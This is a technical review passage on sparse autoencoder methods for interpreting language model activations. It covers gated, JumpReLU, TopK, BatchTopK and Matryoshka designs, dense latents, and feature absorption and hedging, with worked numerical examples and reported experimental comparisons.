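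Part of the advantage at other sites may come from ReLU dictionaries that trained badly. At layer 27 of the same model, at most about 3% of the ReLU latents in the residual stream dictionaries ever fired, compared with roughly 30% of the gated ones. The layer 20 comparison is fairer, with 88% of the ReLU latents and 97% of the gated ones in use. ReLU dictionaries also tend to have many latents with tiny values, which raise L0 but contribute little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these could close some of the gap.

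Correcting the shrunken values explains only a small part of the improvement. On the one-layer model, the team froze the directions of trained ReLU autoencoders and fitted a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap between these autoencoders and the gated ones. The gated loss therefore seems to help mainly by producing better encoder and decoder directions, which supports the earlier suspicion that an L1 penalty distorts those directions.

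Better reconstruction did not clearly make latents easier to understand. Raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each of 342 latents from the two larger models was interpretable, without knowing which method had produced it. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The difference was 0.40 for MLP outputs and close to zero at the other two sites.

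A jump also makes the encoder more powerful, which is a problem if an encoder should not extract more than the model can. A transformer's layers contain no step functions, so a gated autoencoder could in principle exploit distinctions that the model can't make. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of this in reconstructions on held-out text or in the human ratings, but neither test shows whether the model uses the latents.

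### A threshold and a penalty on the count

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called gated autoencoders their team's preferred method. Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the jump but dropped the second path and the auxiliary reconstruction. Their JumpReLU autoencoder has one encoder, which computes a number u for each latent, called its pre-activation. Each latent also has a learned positive threshold θ. Its value is

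JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0, where L0 is the number of latents active on the token. The penalty adds λ for each active latent, however strong its activation. It therefore does not shrink activations, and rescaling a latent's encoder and decoder weights cannot reduce it.

The penalty sets the threshold, as an example with one latent shows. Suppose the activation is u times the latent's unit-length column. If the latent fires, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is just the penalty, λ. If it stays off, there is no penalty and the loss is the squared error, u². Firing gives the lower loss when u² exceeds λ, so the best threshold is √λ.

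With λ = 4, the threshold is 2. A latent with u = 3 fires and outputs 3, for a loss of 4 instead of the 9 it would incur by staying off, while the L1 rule outputs 1. A latent with u = 1.5 stays off because the resulting error of 2.25 is less than the penalty of 4 for firing. The gated autoencoder has the same threshold at λ = 4, but multiplying λ by four doubles the JumpReLU threshold and quadruples the gated one.

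### Estimating the gradient of a step

Gradient descent cannot find this threshold directly. For a single token, the loss jumps when θ crosses u. Everywhere else, a small change in θ affects neither the latent's value nor the count, so the derivative is zero.

The average loss over many tokens does have a useful slope, because different tokens have different values of u. Raise θ by a tiny amount δ in the one-latent case. The latent switches off on tokens whose u lies between θ and θ + δ, which make up a share p(θ)δ of all tokens, where p is the probability density of u. Each of these tokens saves λ and adds θ² to the squared error, so the slope of the average loss is

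(θ² − λ) p(θ).

The slope is negative when θ is below √λ, so gradient descent raises the threshold, and positive when θ is above √λ, so gradient descent lowers it. When other latents are active, the same reasoning applies, but θ² is replaced by the actual change in squared error when the latent switches off. The average change over tokens at the threshold is the average of 2θ d·(x − x̂), where d is the latent's decoder column and x̂ is the reconstruction with the latent at half its activation.

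A batch of training data contains almost no tokens with u exactly equal to θ. *Jumping Ahead* therefore uses tokens within a small window around θ, a standard way of estimating a density from samples. The width ε of the window is the bandwidth, and the function that weights the tokens inside it is the kernel. The simplest kernel is a rectangle, which gives them all equal weight. Each token in the window contributes

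(2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ)/ε

to the gradient, tokens outside it contribute nothing, and the training code averages over the whole batch.

Suppose λ = 4, θ = 1 and ε = 0.2, and 10 of 1,000 tokens fall in the window, five on each side of the threshold. For the five just above it, the latent is on and the reconstruction is exact, so each contributes (0 − 4)/0.2 = −20. For the five just below, the latent is off and the error is close to 1, so each contributes about (2 − 4)/0.2 = −10. The sum is about −150, and the average over the batch is about −0.15. The slope formula gives the same result: the estimated density is 10/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.05, and (1 − 4) × 0.05 = −0.15. The slope is negative, so the threshold should rise, as expected when the best value is 2.

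In practice, the programmer replaces two derivatives that are zero almost everywhere. Inside the window, the derivative of the latent's value with respect to θ becomes −θ/ε, and the derivative of the count becomes −1/ε. The chain rule then produces the estimate above. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, keeps the true step function when computing outputs but uses a substitute derivative when computing gradients. The substitution is justified here because it gives an estimate of the slope of the average loss.

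A narrow window gives noisy estimates because it contains few tokens, while a wide one gives biased estimates because it includes tokens far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models and sites when they scaled activations to a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the rectangular kernel with other common ones made little difference.

In this method, the penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds, so all other weights are trained only to reconstruct the activations. The same estimator also works for other functions of L0. For example, replacing the penalty with λ(L0/T − 1)² trains a dictionary whose average L0 is close to a chosen target T.

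### Comparisons on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. The activations came from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

At a given L0, replacing activations with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently raised the language model's loss less than replacing them with gated ones. JumpReLU matched TopK or did slightly better. It also took less compute to train than either, because it needs neither the gated autoencoder's second reconstruction nor TopK's search for the largest values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it only a "mild improvement". Their full comparison covers a single model, though preliminary runs on Pythia gave similar results.

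Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, 405 latents in total, and latents from the three methods received similar ratings. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents per dictionary and then predicted their values from its descriptions. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, with wide variation within each method. The test was fairly easy because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, with the true values hidden. Even an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder scored above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

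Later comparisons have not settled how these methods rank. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe mixed results on Gemma-2-2B between JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch. They conclude that reconstruction alone cannot be used to rank such methods.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

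JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated dictionaries. These dense latents are rare, at under 0.06% of the dictionary even at the highest L0 in *Jumping Ahead*, but they can still make up a noticeable part of the code for a typical token. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which would together add about 8 or more to the average L0.

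The L0 penalty helps explain why some latents are active on many tokens. An L1 penalty is a hundred times larger for an activation of 10 than for one of 0.1, while an L0 penalty is the same for both. Under an L0 penalty, a latent that often activates strongly can therefore stay active on many tokens, as long as it reduces reconstruction error by more than the fixed penalty each time.

Dense latents complicate the comparison between methods because *Jumping Ahead* found them less interpretable than other latents, although they became more interpretable in sparser dictionaries. An extra penalty could discourage dense latents, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it plausible that gated autoencoders are already close to the best possible trade-off without them. If so, removing dense latents would also remove some of JumpReLU's advantage.

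In June 2024, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that methods that reduce shrinkage often produce dense latents, which they considered pathological at high L0. But these methods can also reach a comparable error at a much lower L0, where their latents were at least as good as those of standard autoencoders.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model. Dense latents tend to form pairs with opposite directions, as expected if the model uses a direction along which values are positive on some tokens and negative on others. Because latent activations cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign, and together they could be active on almost every token.

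Sun and colleagues then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that they depend on particular directions in the residual stream rather than arising from training regardless of the data. The team also identified several roles for dense latents, including tracking a token's position, marking parts of speech, promoting words that begin with a certain letter, and adjusting how uncertain the model's predictions are. Some dense latents, however, mainly reconstruct a direction of large variance, which lowers error but need not correspond to anything a person can name.

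Dense latents do not fit the assumption that each feature is absent from most inputs. But if a model represents some properties on a large share of tokens, a penalty that suppresses dense latents would force the dictionary to represent them in some other way.

### Later changes to the recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published its own version of JumpReLU training. It replaces the count with a smooth function that Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had described the year before in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*. The penalty is

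λ Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖),

where the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly proportional to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. For a column of length 1, a latent with a value of 0.1 costs 0.38λ, one at 0.5 costs 0.96λ and one at 3 costs almost exactly λ. Weak latents face something like an L1 penalty, which pushes them toward zero, while strong ones pay a nearly flat charge and shrink very little.

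Anthropic also lets the gradients reach all of the autoencoder's weights, so encoder rows and biases can adapt to the penalty along with the thresholds. It scales activations to an average length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and uses a bandwidth of 2. With 4,096 dimensions, the average length is 64, so the bandwidth is about 3% of it, compared with 0.1% in *Jumping Ahead*. The penalty coefficient rises steadily from zero throughout training. Anthropic also adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which it found extremely helpful against dead latents. It cautioned that it had not extensively tested the effect of every choice, and it published no benchmarks with the recipe.

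*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from later in 2025, compares the two methods in practice. With the original method, L0 barely responded to the penalty coefficient until after about a billion training tokens, and a usable dictionary took around 2 billion, well under the 8 billion used for the main comparisons in *Jumping Ahead*. The post's author also never got the original method to work on toy data with known features. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient as it does in ordinary L1 training, and on toy data it tended to settle near the true number of active features, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty.

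The post doesn't show which change was responsible. The wider window and the additional gradients are likely candidates, because the penalty in the original method acts only through the few tokens that fall very close to a threshold.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using 16 latents did better with Anthropic-style JumpReLU dictionaries than with BatchTopK ones when L0 was high. The post attributes this to JumpReLU's separate thresholds, which can stay near the right level for each latent, while BatchTopK applies a single threshold to the whole dictionary. This is one person's experience on one model and some toy data, but it suggests that JumpReLU autoencoders were hard to train because of the training recipe, not the threshold itself.

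## TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders: fixing the number of active latents

With an L1 or L0 penalty, researchers choose a coefficient and learn how many latents are active on a typical token only after training the autoencoder, so reaching a particular L0 can take several training runs. A TopK autoencoder avoids this search by keeping the k largest pre-activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this design in 2013. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and models of the GPT-4 family in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

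### Keeping the k largest values

The encoder is

z = TopK(W(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged, and training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a small auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because at most k latents can be active, whatever the weights. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to remove negative values, but this has little effect in practice because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive at reasonable values of k.

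Without a penalty, nothing pulls the values of active latents toward zero. For a latent with a true value of 3, the L1 loss with λ = 1 is lowest at f = 2.5, whereas the TopK loss, (3 − f)², is lowest at f = 3.

To check this on real activations, Gao and colleagues froze the set of latents active on each token and found the nonnegative values that best reconstructed the activations. This refitting tended to raise the values in ReLU autoencoders, as expected after shrinkage, but had no consistent direction in TopK autoencoders. Bal found the same in a toy network, where refitting changed the TopK values by an average of −0.05%. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, refitting still reduced the error of both kinds of autoencoder, so the TopK encoder's values are not the best possible ones. It closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so TopK also selects better latents or learns better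 directions.

Among dictionaries of 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as gated autoencoders. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. TopK's advantage was larger when measured by the language model's loss. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than those of the other activation functions at the same L0.

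TopK also removes many weak activations that have little to do with a latent's main pattern. Gao and colleagues used an automatic procedure to describe each latent by short token patterns. The share of a latent's activating tokens that these patterns covered was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision.

### Reading a dictionary at a different k

A trained TopK autoencoder can run with a number of active latents, k′, that differs from the k used in training. If k′ is below k, the strongest latents still give a reasonable partial reconstruction. Raising k′ slightly above k reduces the error a little further, but raising it well above k makes the reconstruction substantially worse, with a milder effect on the language model's loss. Gao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to k. A likely reason is that when a pre-activation falls outside the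 top k on a token, it doesn't affect the reconstruction loss, so training does nothing to make it accurate on that token.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, sums the reconstruction errors at two values of k. Training with the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8 was enough to make the error fall steadily across all values of k′, but it made reconstruction at k itself slightly worse.

The same overfitting appears if, after training, one replaces the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The threshold works as well as TopK when the resulting L0 is below the trained k, but worse when it is above k. With Multi-TopK, the two rules perform almost equally well at every L0.

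### Sharing the budget across tokens

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of how many it needs. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested constraining the average number per token instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens.

Take k = 2 and a batch of two tokens:

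| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second | 2, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 2, 0.3 | 2 |

Both rules keep four values, but TopK discards a 3 and keeps a 0.3. If the columns are perpendicular unit vectors and the pre-activations are the true values, each discarded value adds its square to the error. The total squared error is then 9.05 for TopK and 0.14 for BatchTopK.

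A drawback of the batch rule is that a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. If the first token's last pre-activation were 2.5, BatchTopK would keep all four of its values and leave the second token with none. Bussmann and colleagues therefore use the batch rule only in training. For inference, they record the smallest positive value kept in each batch (2 in the original example), average it over many batches, and use the result as a fixed threshold. This makes the trained autoencoder a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

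*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK with Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for every token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. JumpReLU training also applies a single penalty, the coefficient λ. Researchers choose λ and then measure the resulting L0, whereas with BatchTopK they choose the L0, which determines the multiplier.

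Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally beat TopK on reconstruction error and on the language model's loss. BatchTopK activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It activated very few on the token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information.

BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were mixed. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK was better at both reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better at every k but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. The comparison may understate JumpReLU's performance, because the JumpReLU runs used the original training method and only one billion tokens, about half of what that method needed in the later post on Anthropic's version.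 The team did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some L0 values are incorrect because they make the autoencoder learn the wrong directions. Researchers who compare autoencoders at equal L0 instead treat the value as a matter of preference, with a lower L0 giving shorter codes and a higher L0 giving more accurate ones.

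A small example shows why setting k too low does harm. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with value 1 when present. A third of tokens contain only the first feature, a third only the second, and a third both. With k = 1, the correct dictionary has a squared error of 1 on tokens with both features and 0 on the others. Tilting the second column to (0.6, 0.8), with a matching encoder row, raises the error to 0.36 on tokens with only the second feature but lowers it to 0.04 on tokens with both. The sum over the three kinds of token drops from 1 to 0.40, so training favours a latent that mixes the two features. With k = 2, the correct dictionary would have no error, so mixing the features could not reduce it.

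Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in BatchTopK autoencoders trained on synthetic data with five perpendicular features, an average of two of which were active at a time. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. They then trained another autoencoder at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent where the others were present, those latents gained a negative component of it.

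Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. In their example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 active, and autoencoders trained at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. Only the one trained at 11 learned all the correct features. At 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 none were. The autoencoder trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one on a plot of reconstruction error against L0, the usual basis for comparing methods. Rankings of ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders rest largely on such plots, so these rankings are weak evidence about which method finds a model's features,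 especially at low L0.

The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and decreased to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and increased to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence of the number in the dictionary. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder columns should point in more similar directions. To measure this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

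They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that use only a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, even for larger models. The two researchers conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

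The evidence rules out low values more clearly than it identifies a correct one. For one Gemma layer, the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that a single threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Performance on labelled classification tasks is only one way to judge a dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that raising k improved the match between single latents and known properties, up to a point, but made the latents' activations harder to describe with simple token patterns. An L0 of 200 is also far beyond the range in which the coherence limit guarantees a unique sparsest code.

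Setting L0 too high can do more damage than it did in the test at an L0 of 18. In Bal's toy network, a TopK autoencoder with k = 4 recovered all 22 of the features that the network represented well. A feature counted as recovered if some column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. At k = 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the autoencoder recovered only 11% of these features.

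In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tested TopK on synthetic data with a varying number of active features. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it recovered 98.4% of the 128 features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50, with the same criterion of 0.9. The drop was smaller in the synthetic experiments of *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), where TopK recovered every feature at k = 32 and about 93% at k = 64.

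An autoencoder trained at the correct average L0 can still fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained each autoencoder at an L0 of 20. In the paper's constant setting, TopK recovered nearly all the directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured 67% to 73% of the variance. In the variable setting, every method found only the most frequent features. The test is severe because, by the bound of Garg and colleagues, linear probes for this many features would need several hundred dimensions, up to a constant factor.

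### Letting the number of latents follow the input

BatchTopK varies the number of active latents based only on the size of the pre-activations. *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead predicts how many latents a text needs. A linear probe computes a complexity score from the activation, a sigmoid function converts the score into a value of k, and the encoder applies TopK with that k. One training run replaces a series of runs at different values of k. The method depends on the assumption that complex text contains more active features.

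*SoftSAE* (2026) makes k differentiable, so that gradient descent can learn it along with the weights. It reconstructs activations about as well as strong alternatives and uses more latents on more complex inputs. But it uses more compute, and the transition from soft selection to a hard cutoff during training is delicate.

Another rule, Top-AFA, adds latents until the sum of their squared values nearly matches the squared length of the activation. The two are equal if the active columns are perpendicular and of unit length. In the earlier example, the first token has a squared length of 50.04, and its three largest values account for 50 of it, so the rule would select three latents. The second token has a squared length of 4.10, and its largest value accounts for 4 of it, so the rule would select one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that on real activations the rule seems to produce a much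 higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

Chen and colleagues control how often each latent fires, instead of how many fire on each token. They found that a latent learns a single feature reliably when its firing frequency matches the feature's frequency in the data. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts the encoder biases to meet them. In their synthetic test with exactly three active features per example, both this method and TopK recovered nearly all of the 4,096 features. Group Bias Adaptation also reached three active latents per example without that number being set in advance.

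The paper lists this method as requiring no tuning, but users still have to choose the range of target frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that recovery fell from 100% to 3.9% when that range did not cover the features' true frequencies.

### Allowing negative values

*AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k pre-activations with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. With pre-activations (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. A single latent can then represent two opposed concepts, one with positive values and the other with negative values. One such latent could replace each opposite pair of dense latents.

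The three-direction example illustrates this risk, since "minus d₃" was a shorter but wrong code for d₁ + d₂. Chen and colleagues assume nonnegative values for a similar reason. They argue that the opposite of a feature's direction often stands for something entirely different.

Experimental results conflict on whether AbsTopK outperforms TopK. *AbsTopK* reported better results for its method than for TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, using seven probing and steering tasks and three unsupervised measures. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and suggested that differences in training might explain the conflict.

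## Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

The autoencoders described so far treat their latents as an unordered list, but many properties are nested. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. When one property implies another, training for sparsity can produce a latent that seems to represent the general property but fails to fire on some tokens that have it.

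### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a capital L and another on those that start with a lowercase l. This does little harm, since the two latents together still cover the letter, but it raises the question of whether dictionaries have basic units, which is discussed in a later section.

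In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its direction, though it still fires on others. Someone who looked at the strongest examples of a "starts with S" latent would see only words that start with S and have no reason to suspect that the latent never fires on "short". An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

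Some papers use "absorption" differently. In *HiPACE* (2026), it means that one latent for a family, such as fruit, replaces the separate latents for apple, banana and pear. This happens when the sparsity penalty is too strong. If k members of the family are present at once, separate latents incur a penalty of kλ and leave no error, while a single family latent incurs a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of kα², where α is the size of the part specific to each member. The family latent has the lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

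### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a general property holds on 100 tokens and a specific one holds on 20 of them. Their directions, p and s, are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation is p on 80 tokens and p + s on the other 20. If each property has its own latent, the general latent fires 100 times and the specific one 20 times, for a total of 120.

If the general latent's encoder row changes from p to p − s, and the specific latent's decoder column changes from s to p + s, the general latent's dot product on the 20 shared tokens becomes 1 − 1 = 0. It stays off, and the specific latent alone supplies both directions. The reconstruction is still exact on every token, but the latents fire only 100 times, so the altered dictionary scores better than the correct one on a plot of error against L0.

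As a result, an L0 penalty falls by 20λ. An L1 penalty that accounts for column length falls by less, because p + s has length √2, but the total still drops from 120 to 80 + 20√2 ≈ 108. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees a place for another latent that can reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on synthetic data, as well as in L1 autoencoders.

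Training can reach this solution gradually. With an encoder row of p − δs and a decoder column of s + δp, the reconstruction is exact for any δ between 0 and 1. Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises. In the example, ignoring column length, the penalty is 120 at δ = 0, 110 at δ = 0.5 and 100 at δ = 1.

By the same arithmetic, the general latent can disappear entirely. Suppose five specific properties, with 20 tokens each, covered all 100 tokens that have p. A general latent and five separate specific latents would fire 200 times in total. If each specific latent also included p, those five would fire 100 times in total and the general latent would never fire.

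Absorption can also be partial. In synthetic data where the general feature varied in strength, a general latent had a value of 0.22 alongside the specific one, when it should have had a value of 1. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general one, the general latent's value on shared examples was 0.67.

### The first-letter experiments

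Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a task with known answers. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. For each letter, the team trained a linear probe on the residual stream and picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction.

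No dictionary's latents matched the probes. At a low L0, the latents rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one, and at a high L0 the reverse was true.

One of the better latents, from layer 3, fired on words that start with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.) This latent did not fire on "short", but another latent fired on variants of that word. The second latent's column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

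The model used this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After the team removed the probe's direction from the latent's column, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The team then defined an absorption rate, which is the share of the tokens correctly assigned to a letter by the probe that show absorption. A token shows absorption if all of the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other language models. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher rates.

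The absorption rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the direction. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to the position of the answer. SAEBench, a suite of tests that many later papers use, therefore measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. Rates from the two methods are not directly comparable.

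### Matryoshka autoencoders

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption but also fewer latents for specific properties. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put small dictionaries inside a large one, like Russian nesting dolls. Training works as follows:

1. Put the latents in a fixed order and choose prefixes of growing size. The main experiments used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and all 65,536.
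2. Encode the activation once, with BatchTopK choosing among all the latents.
3. For each prefix size m, compute a reconstruction from the first m latents alone: x̂ₘ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ.
4. Add up the squared errors ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² of all the prefixes, plus a small auxiliary loss against dead latents.

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training tends to make them represent general properties. The last latents contribute only to the full reconstruction and can represent more specific properties. After training, the full dictionary works like any other dictionary.

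In the counting example, suppose there are two prefixes, and the smaller one contains the general latent but not the specific one. With separate latents, the small prefix reconstructs p + s as p on the 20 shared tokens, which gives a squared error of 1 per token and 20 in total. With absorption, the general latent is off on those tokens, so the small prefix reconstructs p + s as zero, which gives a squared error of 2 per token and 40 in total. The full dictionary has no error in either case. Absorption still saves 20 firings, but it adds 20 to the error. With five prefixes and the specific latent only in the last, it would add 80.

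The team trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Unexplained variance | 28% | 30% |

The extra reconstruction error did little damage to the language model's predictions, which at larger values of L0 were about as good as with BatchTopK. On 35 classification tasks, single-latent classifiers did better with Matryoshka dictionaries than with BatchTopK dictionaries at every L0. Matryoshka dictionaries also outperformed all six other architectures on two tests of whether latents isolate a concept. One test removes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier that should identify professions. The other checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes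 intact.

Descriptions written by a language model predicted when Matryoshka latents fired about as well as they did for BatchTopK latents, so the nested design did not make individual latents easier to describe. Its main benefit is that general latents fire where their descriptions imply they should.

A smaller experiment on a model trained on children's stories shows the difference. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general female-words latent still fired on both.

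Most architectures did worse on many of these tests as Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka dictionaries mostly improved or held steady. But Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where the relevant board properties are known, the nested design had no clear advantage and was slightly worse at high L0.

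The number of prefixes affects the balance between these gains and losses. Using three prefixes instead of five preserved the language model's predictions better but led to more absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but made the predictions and the scores for automated descriptions considerably worse.

### Hedging, the opposite error

In the counting example, the small prefix can reduce its error by representing the general property incorrectly. Suppose it has a single latent with tied weights and no biases. If the latent's direction is exactly p, the total squared error is 20. Tilting the direction toward s, until its s component is 0.24 times its p component, raises the error on the 80 tokens with only the general property but lowers it more on the other 20, so the total falls to about 15.3.

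In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging". They trained a single latent on synthetic data in which, as here, the specific feature was present in 20% of the cases where the general one was. The latent was about a quarter as similar to the specific feature as it was to the general one.

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity when both properties have latents, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error when one of them has none. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent hedging in this hierarchy, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as the correct one. Hedging requires only that the properties be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy, and properties that tend to exclude each other mix with a negative sign. Hedging resembles the mixing at low L0 described in the previous section, but it occurs because the dictionary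 has too few latents, rather than because too few are active on a token.

To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If old latents contained pieces of properties that now had their own latents, their columns should lose those pieces. The team measured how far the old columns moved along the new columns' directions, beyond what random directions would give. The reference was a copy trained further without new latents. One new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

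On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with size but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. This is a problem for nested designs because their inner prefixes are small dictionaries. The innermost prefix in the main Matryoshka experiments had 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging was strong.

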